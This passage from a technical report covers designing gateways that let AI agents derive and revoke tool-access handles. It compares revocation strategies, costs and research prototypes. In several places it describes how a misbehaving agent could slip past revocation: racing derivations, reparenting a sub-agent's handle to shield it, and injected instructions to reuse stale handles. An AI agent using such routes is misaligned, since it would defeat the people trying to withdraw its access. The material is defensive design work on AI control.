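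A gateway could avoid repeating every path check by keeping one version number for the whole tree and raising it after every revocation. It would store each result with the current number and check the path again only if the number had changed.

### When several gateways keep copies

Stored results are safe only if every gateway learns of the change. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens if some don't. They set up two receivers, each passing revocations to four of eight gateways, then blocked the connection from one receiver to its gateways and left everything else running.

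That receiver acknowledged the revocation and stored it durably, so the revocation appeared to the sender to have worked. The receiver's four gateways still admitted all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and those calls changed real files and database rows. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a second set of 30 on separate machines. It repeated exactly because the set-up fixed in advance which calls went to which gateway, so the experiment shows that the gap exists but not how common it is.

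With several gateways, `revoke` should wait until each one confirms that it now refuses the handle, or all of them should read the same database and refuse calls when they can't reach it. Otherwise the planner could get a success message while the coder was still writing to the repository through a gateway that hadn't applied the revocation.

Short expiry times limit the damage but don't replace revocation. If handles last five minutes and agents have to renew them, a missed revocation takes effect within five minutes, but a misbehaving coder can do a lot to a repository in that time.

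### Conditions the design depends on

Only the gateway may create handles. A model can request one, but the request carries no authority until the gateway has checked it and saved a record. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes this approach in a system for coding agents. A language model proposes what access a task needs, and the surrounding program decides what access to grant. A malicious instruction in a file might lead the coder to request more access on the tester's behalf, but the coder can't grant more than it has.

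Each child's rights must lie within its parent's. This is easy to check for a list of operations, since "read and write" includes "read". It is harder for rules about arguments, such as patterns for branch names or shell commands, because it may be unclear whether one pattern covers everything another does. With ancestor checking, the gateway doesn't need to compare rules. It tests each call against the restrictions of the handle used and all its ancestors, so a child's rule can only narrow what its ancestors allow, however badly the coder wrote it. Redell's chains combined rights in the same way.

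The gateway also needs a rule for requests that exceed the parent's rights. The harness in *Authority Is Not a String* grants the sub-agent only the part those rights cover, while AgentCap rejects the whole request as malformed. Rejection is probably better for AI agents, because the coder then finds out straight away that the tester won't have the access it expects.

AgentCap requires a child's call budget to be no larger than its parent's. On its own, that rule would allow a planner with ten calls left to give ten to each of three coders. The gateway could prevent this by counting each call against the handle used and all its ancestors, so the three coders would share the planner's ten calls.

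The gateway must also accept a handle only from its holder's session. Otherwise, the coder could skip `derive` and send the tester the string C, and the tree would not show that the tester had access. The coder can still make calls on the tester's behalf and pass on the results. No gateway can easily prevent that, but those calls use the coder's handle and stop when the planner revokes it.

Finally, a handle that a tool returns must become a child of the handle used to get it. The coder might use C to open a database connection, and the tool might return a string that then works without C. If the coder receives that string unchanged, revoking C won't end the connection. The gateway should keep the string, create a child of C to stand for it and give the coder only the child's identifier. The gateway can return a result unchanged if it names an object without granting access to it, such as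 a pull request number that can't be used without a handle to the repository.

Agents can then share some resources and keep others separate. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) describes an orchestrating agent whose sub-agents research products to buy. They should all fill the same shopping basket, but each needs its own browser. In a gateway with a derivation tree, the orchestrator would create the basket and derive a handle to it for each sub-agent. Each sub-agent would use its own handle to the browser tool to open a browser. Revoking one sub-agent's handles would close its browser and leave the basket available to the others.

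### Deriving a handle during a revocation

Suppose the planner revokes C at the moment when the coder is deriving a handle, T2, for a second tester. If the gateway marks descendants and doesn't lock any records, this can happen:

| Step | Planner's revocation | Coder's derivation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | gateway checks C and finds it live |
| 2 | gateway lists the descendants of C and finds only T | |
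| 3 | gateway marks C and T as revoked | |
| 4 | | gateway saves T2 as a live child of C |

T2 has escaped revocation. Its record is still marked live, and under this strategy the gateway checks only that record when the second tester makes a call. A misbehaving coder could make such an escape more likely by constantly deriving handles.

To fix this, `revoke` has to mark each handle before it lists that handle's children, and `derive` has to check the parent and save the child in one step that no revocation can interrupt. If the coder's derivation finishes before the gateway marks C, T2 is already in the table when the gateway lists C's children. If it comes later, `derive` fails because C is already marked as revoked. The same is true at each level further down, so revocation can't miss a handle derived below T either.

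RuVix's revoke function also marks a node before visiting its children, and its function for adding a child returns an error if the parent is no longer valid. In an ordinary database, putting each operation in a transaction may not be enough. Under a common setting called snapshot isolation, each transaction works from its own view of the data. The derivation could read C as live while the revocation missed T2, and the database would accept both because they changed different records. To prevent this, `derive` locks the parent's record in the pseudocode, and `revoke` has to take the same lock before it marks the record.

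seL4 copes differently. When its loop resumes after a pause, it also deletes any copy that a program made in the meantime. Ancestor checking avoids the problem altogether. T2 might still end up in the table, but its path leads through C, so it never works.

Calls that have already started create a related race. If the gateway accepts the tester's request just before the planner revokes C, the tool may still change the repository just after the revocation. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this for tasks spread over several outside services. Its protocol first stops new authority from being issued under the old grant. Each service then sets up a fence at the point where it would carry out an effect, and from then on rejects anything that depends on that grant. The service must also report whatever it accepted before its fence went up.

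In small tests by Zhu and Wang, an effect that the system had already scheduled still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only stopped new authority. Stopping new authority and also setting up a fence blocked the effect in two runs. A cancellation request is therefore a poor substitute for those two steps. In MCP and Agent2Agent, cancelling is cooperative, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

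A gateway can set up the fence for calls it hasn't yet forwarded. Once a request has reached an outside tool, the gateway can only request that the tool stop and report to the planner what is still running, which is why `revoke` in the pseudocode returns a list. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists among its questions for reviewers whether revoking a task also stops pending or in-flight calls. If a connection has failed and the gateway can't determine whether the tool acted, it should report the outcome as unknown. Zhu and Wang's protocol likewise never treats a timeout as success.

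The same problem can affect handles that a tool returns. If the planner revokes C while the coder's request for a database connection is running, the connection arrives after C has stopped working. The gateway then cannot derive a child of C for the connection, so it should close the connection instead of passing it on.

### Who may revoke

The design lets an agent revoke any handle below one it holds, including those that other agents handed out. Suppose the coder has started a tester and a documentation writer, and the planner learns that the tester is leaking files. If only the coder could revoke T, and the coder was busy or had crashed, the planner would have to revoke C and stop all three agents. Under the broader rule, the planner can revoke T directly, but it needs a way to see what lies below its handle, such as RuVix's preview function.

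Agents should also be able to give up their own handles, for example when they finish a risky step. Dropping C also cuts off the tester, so the gateway should warn the coder if C has children.

RuVix treats revoking as a separate right, so an agent that holds a capability with only read and write rights can't revoke it. For a monitoring agent, the gateway could create a record that points to C and permits `revoke` but no tool calls. RuVix also accepts requests that invalidate one capability and leave its descendants in place.

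Each record in this design has one parent. *VERA* (2026) covers agents that receive authority from several sources and should keep working as long as one source remains.

### What happens when the parent finishes

Sub-agents often finish before the agents they started. The gateway then has to decide what becomes of the handles they passed on:

| When the coder finishes | Tester's access | How the planner can end it later | What the gateway does |
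|---|---|---|---|
| Children end too | ends | not needed | revokes everything below C |
| Children move to the grandparent | continues | by revoking T | makes P the parent of T |
| Children stay in place | continues | by revoking C or T | keeps C's record but closes it to the coder |

Ending the child agents makes sense when their work has no purpose without the parent. For example, if the coder has already reported its result, nobody may be waiting for the tester's. The agent program can tell the gateway when a coder has finished, but not if the program has crashed. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, a scheme in which a parent must regularly prove that it is still running. If the proofs stop, the credentials below it stop working within a limited time. However, a network fault that lasts longer than this limit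 also cuts off healthy agents.

seL4 moves the children up when a program deletes a capability. This saves storage but has two drawbacks for a gateway. One is that the tester could gain access it wasn't meant to have. Suppose the coder gave the tester a handle whose only restriction was "read", relying on C to limit it to one branch. Once P is T's parent, C is no longer on T's path, so its limit no longer applies and the tester can read the whole repository. To prevent this, the gateway would have to copy C's restrictions into T's record before moving T.

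A coder could also use the move to protect the tester from a revocation. If the coder finishes a moment before the planner revokes C, T has already moved and survives. The planner can still revoke T, but only if it knows T exists.

Leaving the children in place avoids both drawbacks. C gets a third state, "finished", in which nobody can use it for calls but the path through it remains valid. The planner can still name C and remove the tester, and the gateway can delete C's record once nothing is left below it. A gateway that marks descendants must not count "finished" as "revoked". RuVix's revoke function, for example, stops at any node that is no longer valid, so it would miss a live handle below a node that someone had invalidated without its descendants.

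When the giver derives a handle, it should probably be able to choose whether the handle ends when the giver finishes, and by default it should end. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed plan, and this default would stop the tester's tool calls at least when the coder has finished. A coder that deliberately starts a long test run could ask for the tester's handle to stay valid until it expires. Stopped agents can also resume, as sub-agents can in Claude Code, and the gateway would then have to reopen the old handle or have the main agent derive a new one.

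### What MCP and current gateways offer

MCP moved closer to this design in one respect when its July 2026 release removed sessions. A server that needs to keep state between calls now creates a handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this worked better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another.

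Alexander's proposal, which led to the change, shows why a gateway couldn't have relied on the old sessions to identify agents. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one session open while they ran. There was no convention for whether a sub-agent shared its parent's session or got its own.

MCP's handles lack most of what a derivation tree needs. The protocol treats a handle as an ordinary string, with no type of its own and no parent, and has no operation for deriving or revoking one. Nothing marks a string in a result as a handle, so a gateway would need a list, for each tool, of the result fields that grant access. Alexander mentions marking such fields as a possible later addition.

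The security advice matches the design more closely. Alexander recommends that a server with authentication check both the handle and the caller's identity on every call, because handles end up in chat logs and sub-agents' prompts. A server without authentication can check only that the caller has the handle, so the handle should have at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. A reference architecture from the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, also generates 128 random bits per handle and treats handle storage as security-sensitive.

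Identifying the caller is harder. Each MCP request should name the client program and its version, but this is optional, and a planner and its tester running in the same program would give the same name. Requests can also carry tracing data that links an operation to the one that caused it, but this data is meant for debugging. The client fills it in, so a gateway that used it to record each agent's parent would let any agent claim any parent.

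The new release does help gateways in smaller ways. The method and the tool name are now in HTTP headers, so a gateway can make a first decision without reading the rest of the request. A tool's parameters, which could include the handle, can also be copied into headers. Servers may show different tools to callers with different credentials, so a gateway could show an agent only the tools it has a handle for. But a sub-agent that reuses its parent's stored list would see tools it can't use, and the gateway still has to check every call.

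Narrower access for sub-agents is still at the planning stage. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, last updated on 16 November, MCP authorization assumes a person at a browser, but callers now include agents whose sub-agents should have less authority than they do. The group that will work on agent identity is just forming. The next protocol version is due on 30 March 2027.

OAuth, the standard that MCP uses for authorization, can record part of a derivation tree. An access token can contain an `act` claim, which names each party in a chain of delegation. But *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, a June draft by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), explains that the `act` claim doesn't include the limits that applied at each step, and that the server issuing the token writes it without confirmation from the delegating agent. The draft proposes a new claim to fill the gap.

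Gateways in use today mainly check who is calling. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, runs one in front of more than 60 MCP servers with over 1,100 tools. According to Snap's *MCP Gateway*, employees and the company's agent Casper made about 1.6 million calls through it in one week of October 2026. An early test failed because the call reached the receiving service under the MCP server's own account instead of the engineer's. When an agent acts for a person, Snap now requires that both have permission to make the call. This rule covers one person and one agent, whereas the tester's access depends on a chain of three agents.

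The open-source proxy agentgateway provides routing, policy checks and logging. *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) notes that the proxy can also exchange one token for another if the operator configures it correctly. Token exchange could give each sub-agent its own credential, but the operator would still have to add the derivation tree.

MCP allows a gateway to offer `derive` and `revoke` as ordinary tools and keep the tree in its own database. The programs that run the agents would need to change, however, to give each sub-agent a separate secret and keep it from the others. In Claude Code, a sub-agent shares its parent's connection by default, so the gateway cannot tell the two apart.

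## What would the gateway's tree cost in storage and time?

A derivation tree for more than a thousand agents would take up about 4.4 MB. Checking a handle against it would take a tiny fraction of the time that agents spend waiting for their models. Storage and time become problems mainly when agents create handles without limit, when nobody removes old records, or when several gateway servers have to keep consistent records of which handles still work.

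### A cost model for the three strategies

For a given handle, let *n* be the number of handles derived from it, directly or through others, and let *d* be the number of records above it, including the gateway's own. For the tester's handle T, *d* is 3, because C, P and G are above it.

| | Mark every descendant | Check every ancestor | Compare versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records written per derivation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
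| Records read per call | 1 | *d* + 1 | *d* + 1 |
| Records changed per revocation | *n* + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra bytes per record | about 32, for an index of children | none | 16, for two version numbers |

With marking, the gateway can check a call in one read only if each record contains every limit that applies to it. If a call must satisfy the restrictions of every ancestor, the gateway has to either read the ancestors' records on each call or copy their restrictions into each new child's record.

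The other two strategies can revoke without an index of children. But they need either that index or a scan of the whole table to show an agent what lies below its handle or to remove dead records.

### An example with 1,111 agents

Suppose a planner starts ten agents, each of them starts ten more, and each of those starts another ten. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents, including the planner. Claude Code limits running sub-agents to 20 by default, so few users would see a team this large today. Each agent holds 20 handles, and for every agent it starts, it derives a new handle from each of its own.

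The gateway then stores 1,111 × 20 = 22,220 records, plus its own 20 at the top. At 200 bytes each, the records take about 4.4 MB. The identifiers of the handle, its parent and its holder use 48 of the 200 bytes, leaving about 150 for everything else. An index of children would add 0.7 MB. Even if long lists of permitted commands made every record ten times larger, the tree would easily fit in an ordinary server's memory.

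Each of the planner's handles has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 descendants. The work of revoking depends on the strategy:

| Revoked handles | Handles that stop working | Records changed by marking | Records changed with ancestor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the planner's | 1,111 | 1,111 | 1 |
| One held by an agent in the first layer | 111 | 111 | 1 |
| All 20 held by that agent | 2,220 | 2,220 | 20 |
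| All 20 of the planner's | 22,220 | 22,220 | 20 |

Raising a version also changes one record, but only the 1,110 handles below the planner's stop working.

Marking is faster if the gateway sends the updates together. Dragonfly, which makes a competing product, measured 548,000 writes a second on the in-memory database Valkey 9.0. At that rate, 1,111 updates take about 2 milliseconds. If the gateway waits for each update before sending the next, and a round trip takes a millisecond, the same revocation takes over a second. Until the gateway marks an agent's record, that agent can keep making calls.

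For an agent in the bottom layer, *d* is 4, so checking every ancestor or comparing versions takes five reads per call and marking takes one.

### Compared with model and tool calls

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. The median model generation took 5.7 seconds and the median tool call 0.3 seconds. Codex took a further 0.13 seconds around a typical call for steps such as approval and starting a shell. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) found a shorter median wait for the model, 2.7 seconds, in customer-service agents that wrote short replies. An agent therefore makes very roughly one tool call every three to six seconds.

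Calls through existing MCP gateways are also slow compared with a database read. In *GatewayBench* (2026), the average call took about 0.6 seconds through gateways that only forward it and 0.1 to 0.2 seconds through the two fastest. One gateway took up to 5.4 seconds because it returned long listings of servers and tools. Little of this time has to come from the gateway itself. *Cartograph* (2026) reports that its gateway added about 5 milliseconds, or 0.8%, to a direct call, which spent most of its time starting the tool's server.

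How long five reads take depends mostly on where the gateway keeps the tree. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) measured averages of 0.005 to 0.045 milliseconds for whole operations in the memory of an MCP-style server with authorization. According to AWS, the in-memory database behind Amazon's advertising system finishes 99% of requests in under 5 milliseconds. In *AI/ML Model Cards in Edge AI Cyberinfrastructure* (2025), fetching a record of a few kilobytes took 7.5 milliseconds through an ordinary web interface and 3.6 times as long through an MCP server. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) assumes, without measuring, that a network round trip within one cloud region takes 30 milliseconds.

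| Where the tree is | One read | Five reads in a row | Share of a six-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway's own memory | 0.045 ms | 0.2 ms | 0.004% |
| In-memory database, slow request | 5 ms | 25 ms | 0.4% |
| Separate web service | 7.5 ms | 38 ms | 0.6% |
| Database 30 ms away | 30 ms | 150 ms | 2.5% |

Only the last row is a concern, since 150 milliseconds is half as long as a typical tool call. Most of that delay is avoidable. A handle's parent never changes in this design, so each handle's record could list all its ancestors, which takes 64 bytes for a bottom-layer handle. The gateway could then fetch the handle's record in one round trip and those of all four ancestors in another.

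If the gateway shares its database with other services, their large requests can also delay its reads. Valkey reported in November 2026 that a few 10 MB requests a second had pushed the slowest 0.1% of reads and writes in a busy workload to 26.2 milliseconds or more. Version 9.0 cut that figure to 3.10 milliseconds.

Throughput isn't a concern at this scale. If all 1,111 agents made a call every six seconds, the gateway would handle about 185 calls and 900 reads a second, far fewer than the 100,000 requests a second in that Valkey workload.

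Checking ancestors takes more work in total than marking. If each agent made 101 tool calls, the average for a session in the study by Zhu and colleagues, the longer checks would add about 440,000 reads, while revoking one of the planner's handles would save only 1,110 writes. But the reads are spread across many calls, each of which follows seconds of waiting, while marking does all its writes when the planner most needs access to end.

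### Runaway agents, old records and quotas

A model that requests a new handle every six seconds adds 600 records an hour, or 120 KB. An agent's script is a greater risk if it can call the gateway directly. At 1,000 new handles a second, it would add 720 MB an hour.

Chains of handles can also grow too deep. *SemperOS* (Hille, Asmussen and colleagues, 2019) describes two malicious programs that pass a capability back and forth, adding a step to the chain each time. If a gateway checks every ancestor, a single call using the last handle in a chain of 10,000 would need about 10,000 reads. The gateway should therefore refuse to derive handles beyond a fixed depth. A limit of 16 would leave plenty of room for today's agents.

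Charging each derived handle to its creator's allowance limits the total number of records. In the example, the user gives the planner an allowance of 22,200:

| Layer | Allowance per agent | Used for handles it derives | Passed to each of its ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 22,200 | 200 | 2,200 |
| First | 2,200 | 200 | 200 |
| Second | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | none |

An agent in the second layer that gets stuck in a loop can then create at most 200 records, or 40 KB, without using up any other agent's allowance.

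A record should count against an agent's limit until the gateway deletes it. If it stopped counting at revocation, an agent could derive and revoke handles in a loop and fill the table with dead records. However, an honest agent might have to wait for clean-up before it can derive more handles, so when an agent reaches its limit, the gateway should clean up that agent's dead records first.

Checking ancestors makes this clean-up more important, because revoking a handle leaves all its descendants in the table, still marked as live. A background job can delete them in small batches, starting at the bottom of the tree so that no record loses its parent. If a parent is missing, the gateway should refuse the call.

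Barrelfish, a research operating system that runs a separate kernel on each processor core, cleans up in a similar way. It lists the capabilities to delete, then deletes them one at a time, handling other requests in between. Gerber (2018), in *Authorization, Protection, and Allocation of Memory in a Large System*, found that deleting a table with 256 capabilities, each the only one left for its memory, took 1.7 million cycles, or 0.7 milliseconds. Deletion time grew in proportion to the number of occupied slots in the table. Barrelfish makes its list without interruption, which Gerber thought might cause trouble with very large tables. A gateway could split the listing into smaller steps too.

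Audit records need separate storage. An organisation that ran the example 100 times a day and kept every record for a year would accumulate about 160 GB. The gateway doesn't need these records to check calls, so it can move them to an ordinary log. An agent that keeps deriving and revoking handles would still fill the log, so the gateway also needs a limit on how many handles each agent may derive per minute.

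Shared call budgets could take the gateway more time than revocation, because each call from the bottom layer updates five records, whichever revocation strategy the gateway uses. All agents working under the planner's repository handle would also update the same record. To reduce these updates, the gateway could give each branch its calls in small blocks and update the planner's record once per block.

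### Several gateway servers

A gateway with several servers has to decide which server stores each record. Barrelfish and SemperOS had to make the same decision for capabilities held by programs under different kernels.

Barrelfish doesn't store links between related capabilities on different cores, so a revocation has to contact every core. Gerber measured this on a machine with 20 cores running at 2.5 GHz. Revoking a capability with ten copies, all on one core, took a median of 339,126 cycles, or 136 microseconds. Deleting the copies took only about 42,000 of those cycles. Two broadcasts to all cores, one to mark the copies and one to commit the deletion, took most of the rest. Barrelfish needs these broadcasts even when no other core has a copy, because a core's information about the others may be out of date and another copy may be in progress.

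A revocation that started on a core that didn't own the capability took about 538,000 cycles, because that core had to take over ownership first. The number of other capabilities in the system hardly affected these times.

SemperOS does store the links. Each capability has a parent and a list of children, identified by keys that work across all kernels, so a kernel revoking a capability contacts only the kernels that hold part of its subtree. In a simulation at 2 GHz, revoking a capability with one copy took 1,997 cycles, about a microsecond, when one kernel managed both, and 3,876 cycles when they were split across two kernels. Spreading a subtree over more kernels lets them work in parallel, but the messages between them take so long that 12 extra kernels were only worthwhile above about 80 children.

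A gateway that spreads its tree over several servers would have to copy two precautions from SemperOS. Suppose the records for P, C and T are on three different servers:

- **Revoking.** Someone revokes C, and its server deletes the record while waiting for T's server to reply. If someone now revokes P, C's server finds nothing to revoke and reports success, although T still works. SemperOS prevents this by marking capabilities first and deleting them only after every kernel has replied. Any other revocation that reaches a marked capability waits for the same replies.
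- **Deriving.** If T's server activates the new handle before C's server has listed it as a child, a failure in between leaves the tester with a handle that no revocation of C would find. SemperOS therefore adds the child to the parent's list first and activates it afterwards.

*Enabling Cloud-Scale Distributed Capabilities*, by White, Jing and colleagues, argues that neither Barrelfish nor SemperOS would suit a data centre. If every machine revokes capabilities regularly, Barrelfish's broadcast traffic grows with the square of the number of machines. In SemperOS, one failed machine can split a capability tree in two.

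Their own system records only the points, called *guards*, where a program asks for the ability to revoke. All copies made under a guard share it, much as copies of a capability to an EROS forwarder share the forwarder. The machine that owns a resource stores all the guards for it. Every call already goes to that machine, so checking a guard needs no extra message. Revoking one takes a single round trip. Version numbers let the machine reuse a guard's place in its table without telling the other machines. On a cluster of seven machines, a call that also created, passed on and revoked a capability took about 28 microseconds.

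A gateway could use the same arrangement by keeping all handles for a tool on the server that holds that tool's credential. In the example, each tool's branch has 1,111 records and takes 222 KB. The server could check any path in its own memory, and a failure would affect only the tools on that server. Cutting off an agent completely would take more messages, up to one for each of its 20 tools. This arrangement seems best until a tool becomes too busy for one server.

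### Caching and prompt revocation

Once several servers handle calls for the same tool, each may cache the results of its checks, but it could then admit a call whose authority has been revoked.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compares four ways to limit such calls in a simulated agent that makes 100 calls per unit of time, or tick, and loses its access at the start:

| Method | Calls after revocation | Calculation |
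|---|---|---|
| Result valid for 60 ticks | 6,000 | 100 × 60 |
| Check every 23 ticks, with a delay of 1 tick | 2,400 | 100 × (23 + 1) |
| Send a notice at once, with a delay of 5 ticks | 500 | 100 × 5 |
| Result valid for 50 calls | 50 | 50 |

The simulated agent works at a constant speed, so these results follow directly from the formulas. At the pace of an AI agent, the order can change. An agent that makes a call every six seconds can make at most 10 more calls on a cached result valid for a minute, but 50 on one valid for 50 calls, which would last five minutes. If each of the 1,111 handles in the planner's subtree has its own cached result, the totals are about 11,000 and 55,000 calls. A short time limit is therefore better for agents that wait for a model between calls, though a call limit suits fast scripts.

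Version numbers avoid the choice. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions, treats a cached decision as valid only while the policy version and the relevant state stay the same. *ProcRoute* (2026), which controls which programs may use certain network routes, measured such a check at 1.6 microseconds. After the version number increased, it blocked all of the next 1,000 messages within about 27 microseconds. It also blocked programs whose access nobody had revoked, because their permissions carried the old number too.

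If a tool gateway rechecks the path instead of refusing, each revocation triggers at most one new path check per cached handle, or about 111,000 reads if all 22,220 handles are in use.

The servers still have to get the current number. If each reads it from a shared database before every call, a 30-millisecond round trip adds 0.5% to a six-second step, and a revocation applies to every call that starts after the database has recorded it. This would probably be too slow for a kernel, since a message in Elkaduwe's seL4 prototype took only about 200 cycles. The delay is small for agents that wait seconds for their models, and a gateway could reserve caching, limited by time or number of calls, for scripts that make hundreds of calls a second.

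## What have agent systems built for revoking delegated authority?

Researchers have built several systems that withdraw access from running AI agents. Some record a tree of agents, some check an agent's ancestors before each action, and others let access expire unless a parent keeps renewing it. All the revocation measurements described here come from research prototypes. Only one of these systems has a test that cuts off several layers of running sub-agents.

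### Retiring an agent and everything below it

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes the design closest to seL4's. L3M is a system from Amazon researchers for running long-lived agents, and it stores all their state in Git, a version-control system. A shared ledger records every agent, its parent and the grants it has received. An agent can't write its own grant, but its parent or a person can. When an agent starts, L3M creates a token for each kind of access in its grant, such as a directory or a network allowance. Every operation that touches files, the network or another process needs one of these tokens.

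L3M revokes all of an agent's authority by *retiring* the agent. It deletes the agent's grant and working directory, so nothing can run as that agent again, but it keeps the log of what the agent did. If the agent has children, L3M retires the whole subtree, starting with the deepest agents. Retiring the coder would remove the tester first and then the coder, whether or not the planner knew about the tester. A parent can also write a rule that retires a child when an event such as a deadline occurs.

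With this order, no agent outlives its parent. But the coder still exists while L3M retires the tester, so a system that uses this order also has to stop the coder from starting another tester in the meantime.

Retirement ends the whole agent. For a smaller change, such as removing access to one repository, the parent or a person can rewrite the agent's grant. One of L3M's machine-checked proofs about its own code shows that a child's grant never exceeds its parent's when the child starts. The proof doesn't cover later changes, so narrowing the coder's grant might leave a running tester with more access than the coder. With ancestor checks, the tester's access would shrink automatically.

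None of L3M's seven main guarantees covers retiring a subtree. The evaluation compares L3M with Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. It measures how much agents can do without review, how useful their self-written tools are, and how much overhead review adds.

### Listing every ancestor

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* applies ancestor checks to agents that rewrite their own code. Each new version of an agent is a *generation* with one parent, and its record lists its own identifier and those of all its ancestors. A ledger outside the agents' control holds the revoked identifiers. Before an agent's action takes effect, a *broker* checks the agent's record against the ledger and refuses the action if any identifier in the record has been revoked.

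If the planner, coder and tester were generations P, C and T, the tester's record would list all three. Revoking C would put it on the revoked list, and the broker would refuse the tester's next action because the tester's record includes C. The ledger also marks every descendant it knows about. Checking records against the revoked list catches the others, such as a tester that was offline during the revocation and returns with an old approval. This works when each agent has a single line of ancestors, but not for agents with several independent sources of authority, which *VERA* covers.

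Self-modifying agents can also return to an earlier version, which might restore access that someone had since revoked. The protocol therefore gives a restored version a new sequence number and requires a new authorization, even if the code is identical. Similarly, when EROS reuses a node, the node's higher allocation count keeps old capabilities void.

The protocol also divides an agent's remaining budget between its successors instead of giving each a full copy. Restoring an old version of an agent doesn't bring back money the agent has already spent.

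Under the protocol, a generation loses its own access at the moment it hands over to its successors. This prevents an old and a new version from acting at once, but it fits the planner and the coder poorly, because the planner needs to keep using the repository after it starts the coder.

The evaluation checked 32 decisions in each of two implementations, and all 64 results, 28 approvals and 36 refusals, matched the expected ones. The protocol also behaved correctly after crashes at 16 different points and with competing requests run in 32 different orders. Two further tests each used a real descendant or code change, one from OurArk and one from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which are public systems for self-modifying agents. These tests show that the prototype follows its rules in the chosen cases, but not how it would perform with a large population of agents.

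### Ending access when a subgoal is complete

A coding agent often keeps access to a file or service after finishing the part of the task that needed it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor between the model and its tools that ends such access early.

In PORTICO, someone writes a contract before the task starts, listing what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later and which events end each grant. In one example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one file and then finds that it has to edit a second. It requests access, and PORTICO gives it a handle. Once the tests for the change pass, PORTICO invalidates the handle and removes it from the options shown to the model. The model may still have the file's name, but it needs a new grant to edit the file.

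Each PORTICO handle contains the number of the period, or *epoch*, in which it is valid, much as an EROS capability contains an allocation count. The model can't end or extend a grant by writing that it has finished, because PORTICO accepts only events from trusted sources, such as a test that PORTICO launched, the program that runs the agent or an authenticated person. PORTICO keeps no tree of grants, and its evaluation involves a single agent with no sub-agents.

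To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never ended them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read the file again, PORTICO refused all ten times, while the other version always allowed it. In six further cases, a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, received a misleading instruction to reuse an old handle to write a file, change Git data or contact a server. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other version allowed them.

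Any monitor that reliably invalidates handles would get these results, so the figures for completed tasks are more informative. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 under a fixed allowlist. They stayed within the contract in every run under PORTICO, compared with 92% of runs with full access. Santos-Grueiro attributes misses across the main tests to several causes, including grants that were too narrow, requests the contract didn't provide for and erratic model behaviour, so revocation alone doesn't explain the incomplete runs.

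A smaller comparison on real Python projects gives a better idea of how much revoking access during a task reduces success. PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while a version that kept every grant until the end succeeded in all 42. Some contracts ended access too early or gave the agent no trusted way to regain it, and some models never requested a new grant. A gateway that revokes handles during a task should therefore tell the agent how to request access again. In a separate set of 14 tasks on real Python projects, PORTICO completed all of them.

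### Limits without early revocation

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes the Agentic Principal Chain, which limits what a sub-agent can do in the first place but has no operation for withdrawing a grant early. At the start of a session, the system creates a signed record of the permitted resources and actions, the budgets and an expiry time. At each handover, the sub-agent gets only what both its own role and its parent's limits allow. A gateway checks every action and also refuses forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external message.

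These limits apply even if nobody has noticed that an agent is misbehaving. Muruaga tested them by inserting malicious calls into 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack. The gateway reduced the success rate of attempts to send data out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. In normal use, however, the gateway lowered the agents' task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approvals and by 13.9 without them.

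On an idle laptop, excluding network delays, all the checks on one action took a median of 0.05 milliseconds, and no more than 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases. The prototype gave the expected answer in 99 scenarios with two to eight handovers. Muruaga presents no data from production use.

### Letting access expire

Expiry needs no record of descendants. Each handle works for a limited time, and the holder has to get it renewed before that time runs out. To cut off the coder, the planner stops renewing the coder's handle. The tester's handle also expires, because the coder can no longer renew it.

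The drawback is the delay. If a handle lasts *L* and the planner withdraws access at a random moment, the coder can keep using it for *L*/2 on average and *L* at most. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives typical lifetimes of 15 to 60 minutes for OAuth access tokens and 5 to 15 minutes for short-lived certificates.

The delay can be longer further down the chain. Suppose handles last five minutes and the planner renews the coder's for the last time at noon. Just before 12:05, the coder gives the tester a new five-minute handle, which works until almost 12:10. An agent below the tester could keep its access until almost 12:15. The gateway design described earlier avoids this by refusing any handle that would outlast its parent, so all access ends by 12:05. But renewals then have to start at the top of the tree and work down. In the earlier example of 1,111 agents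 with 20 handles each, renewing every handle every five minutes would take about 74 renewals a second.

The number of calls an agent can still make depends on its speed:

| Method | Longest access after revocation | Agent making a call every 6 seconds | Script making 100 calls a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 3,600 s | 600 calls | 360,000 calls |
| Five-minute handle | 300 s | 50 calls | 30,000 calls |
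| Heartbeats at the recommended settings | 40 s | 7 calls | 4,000 calls |
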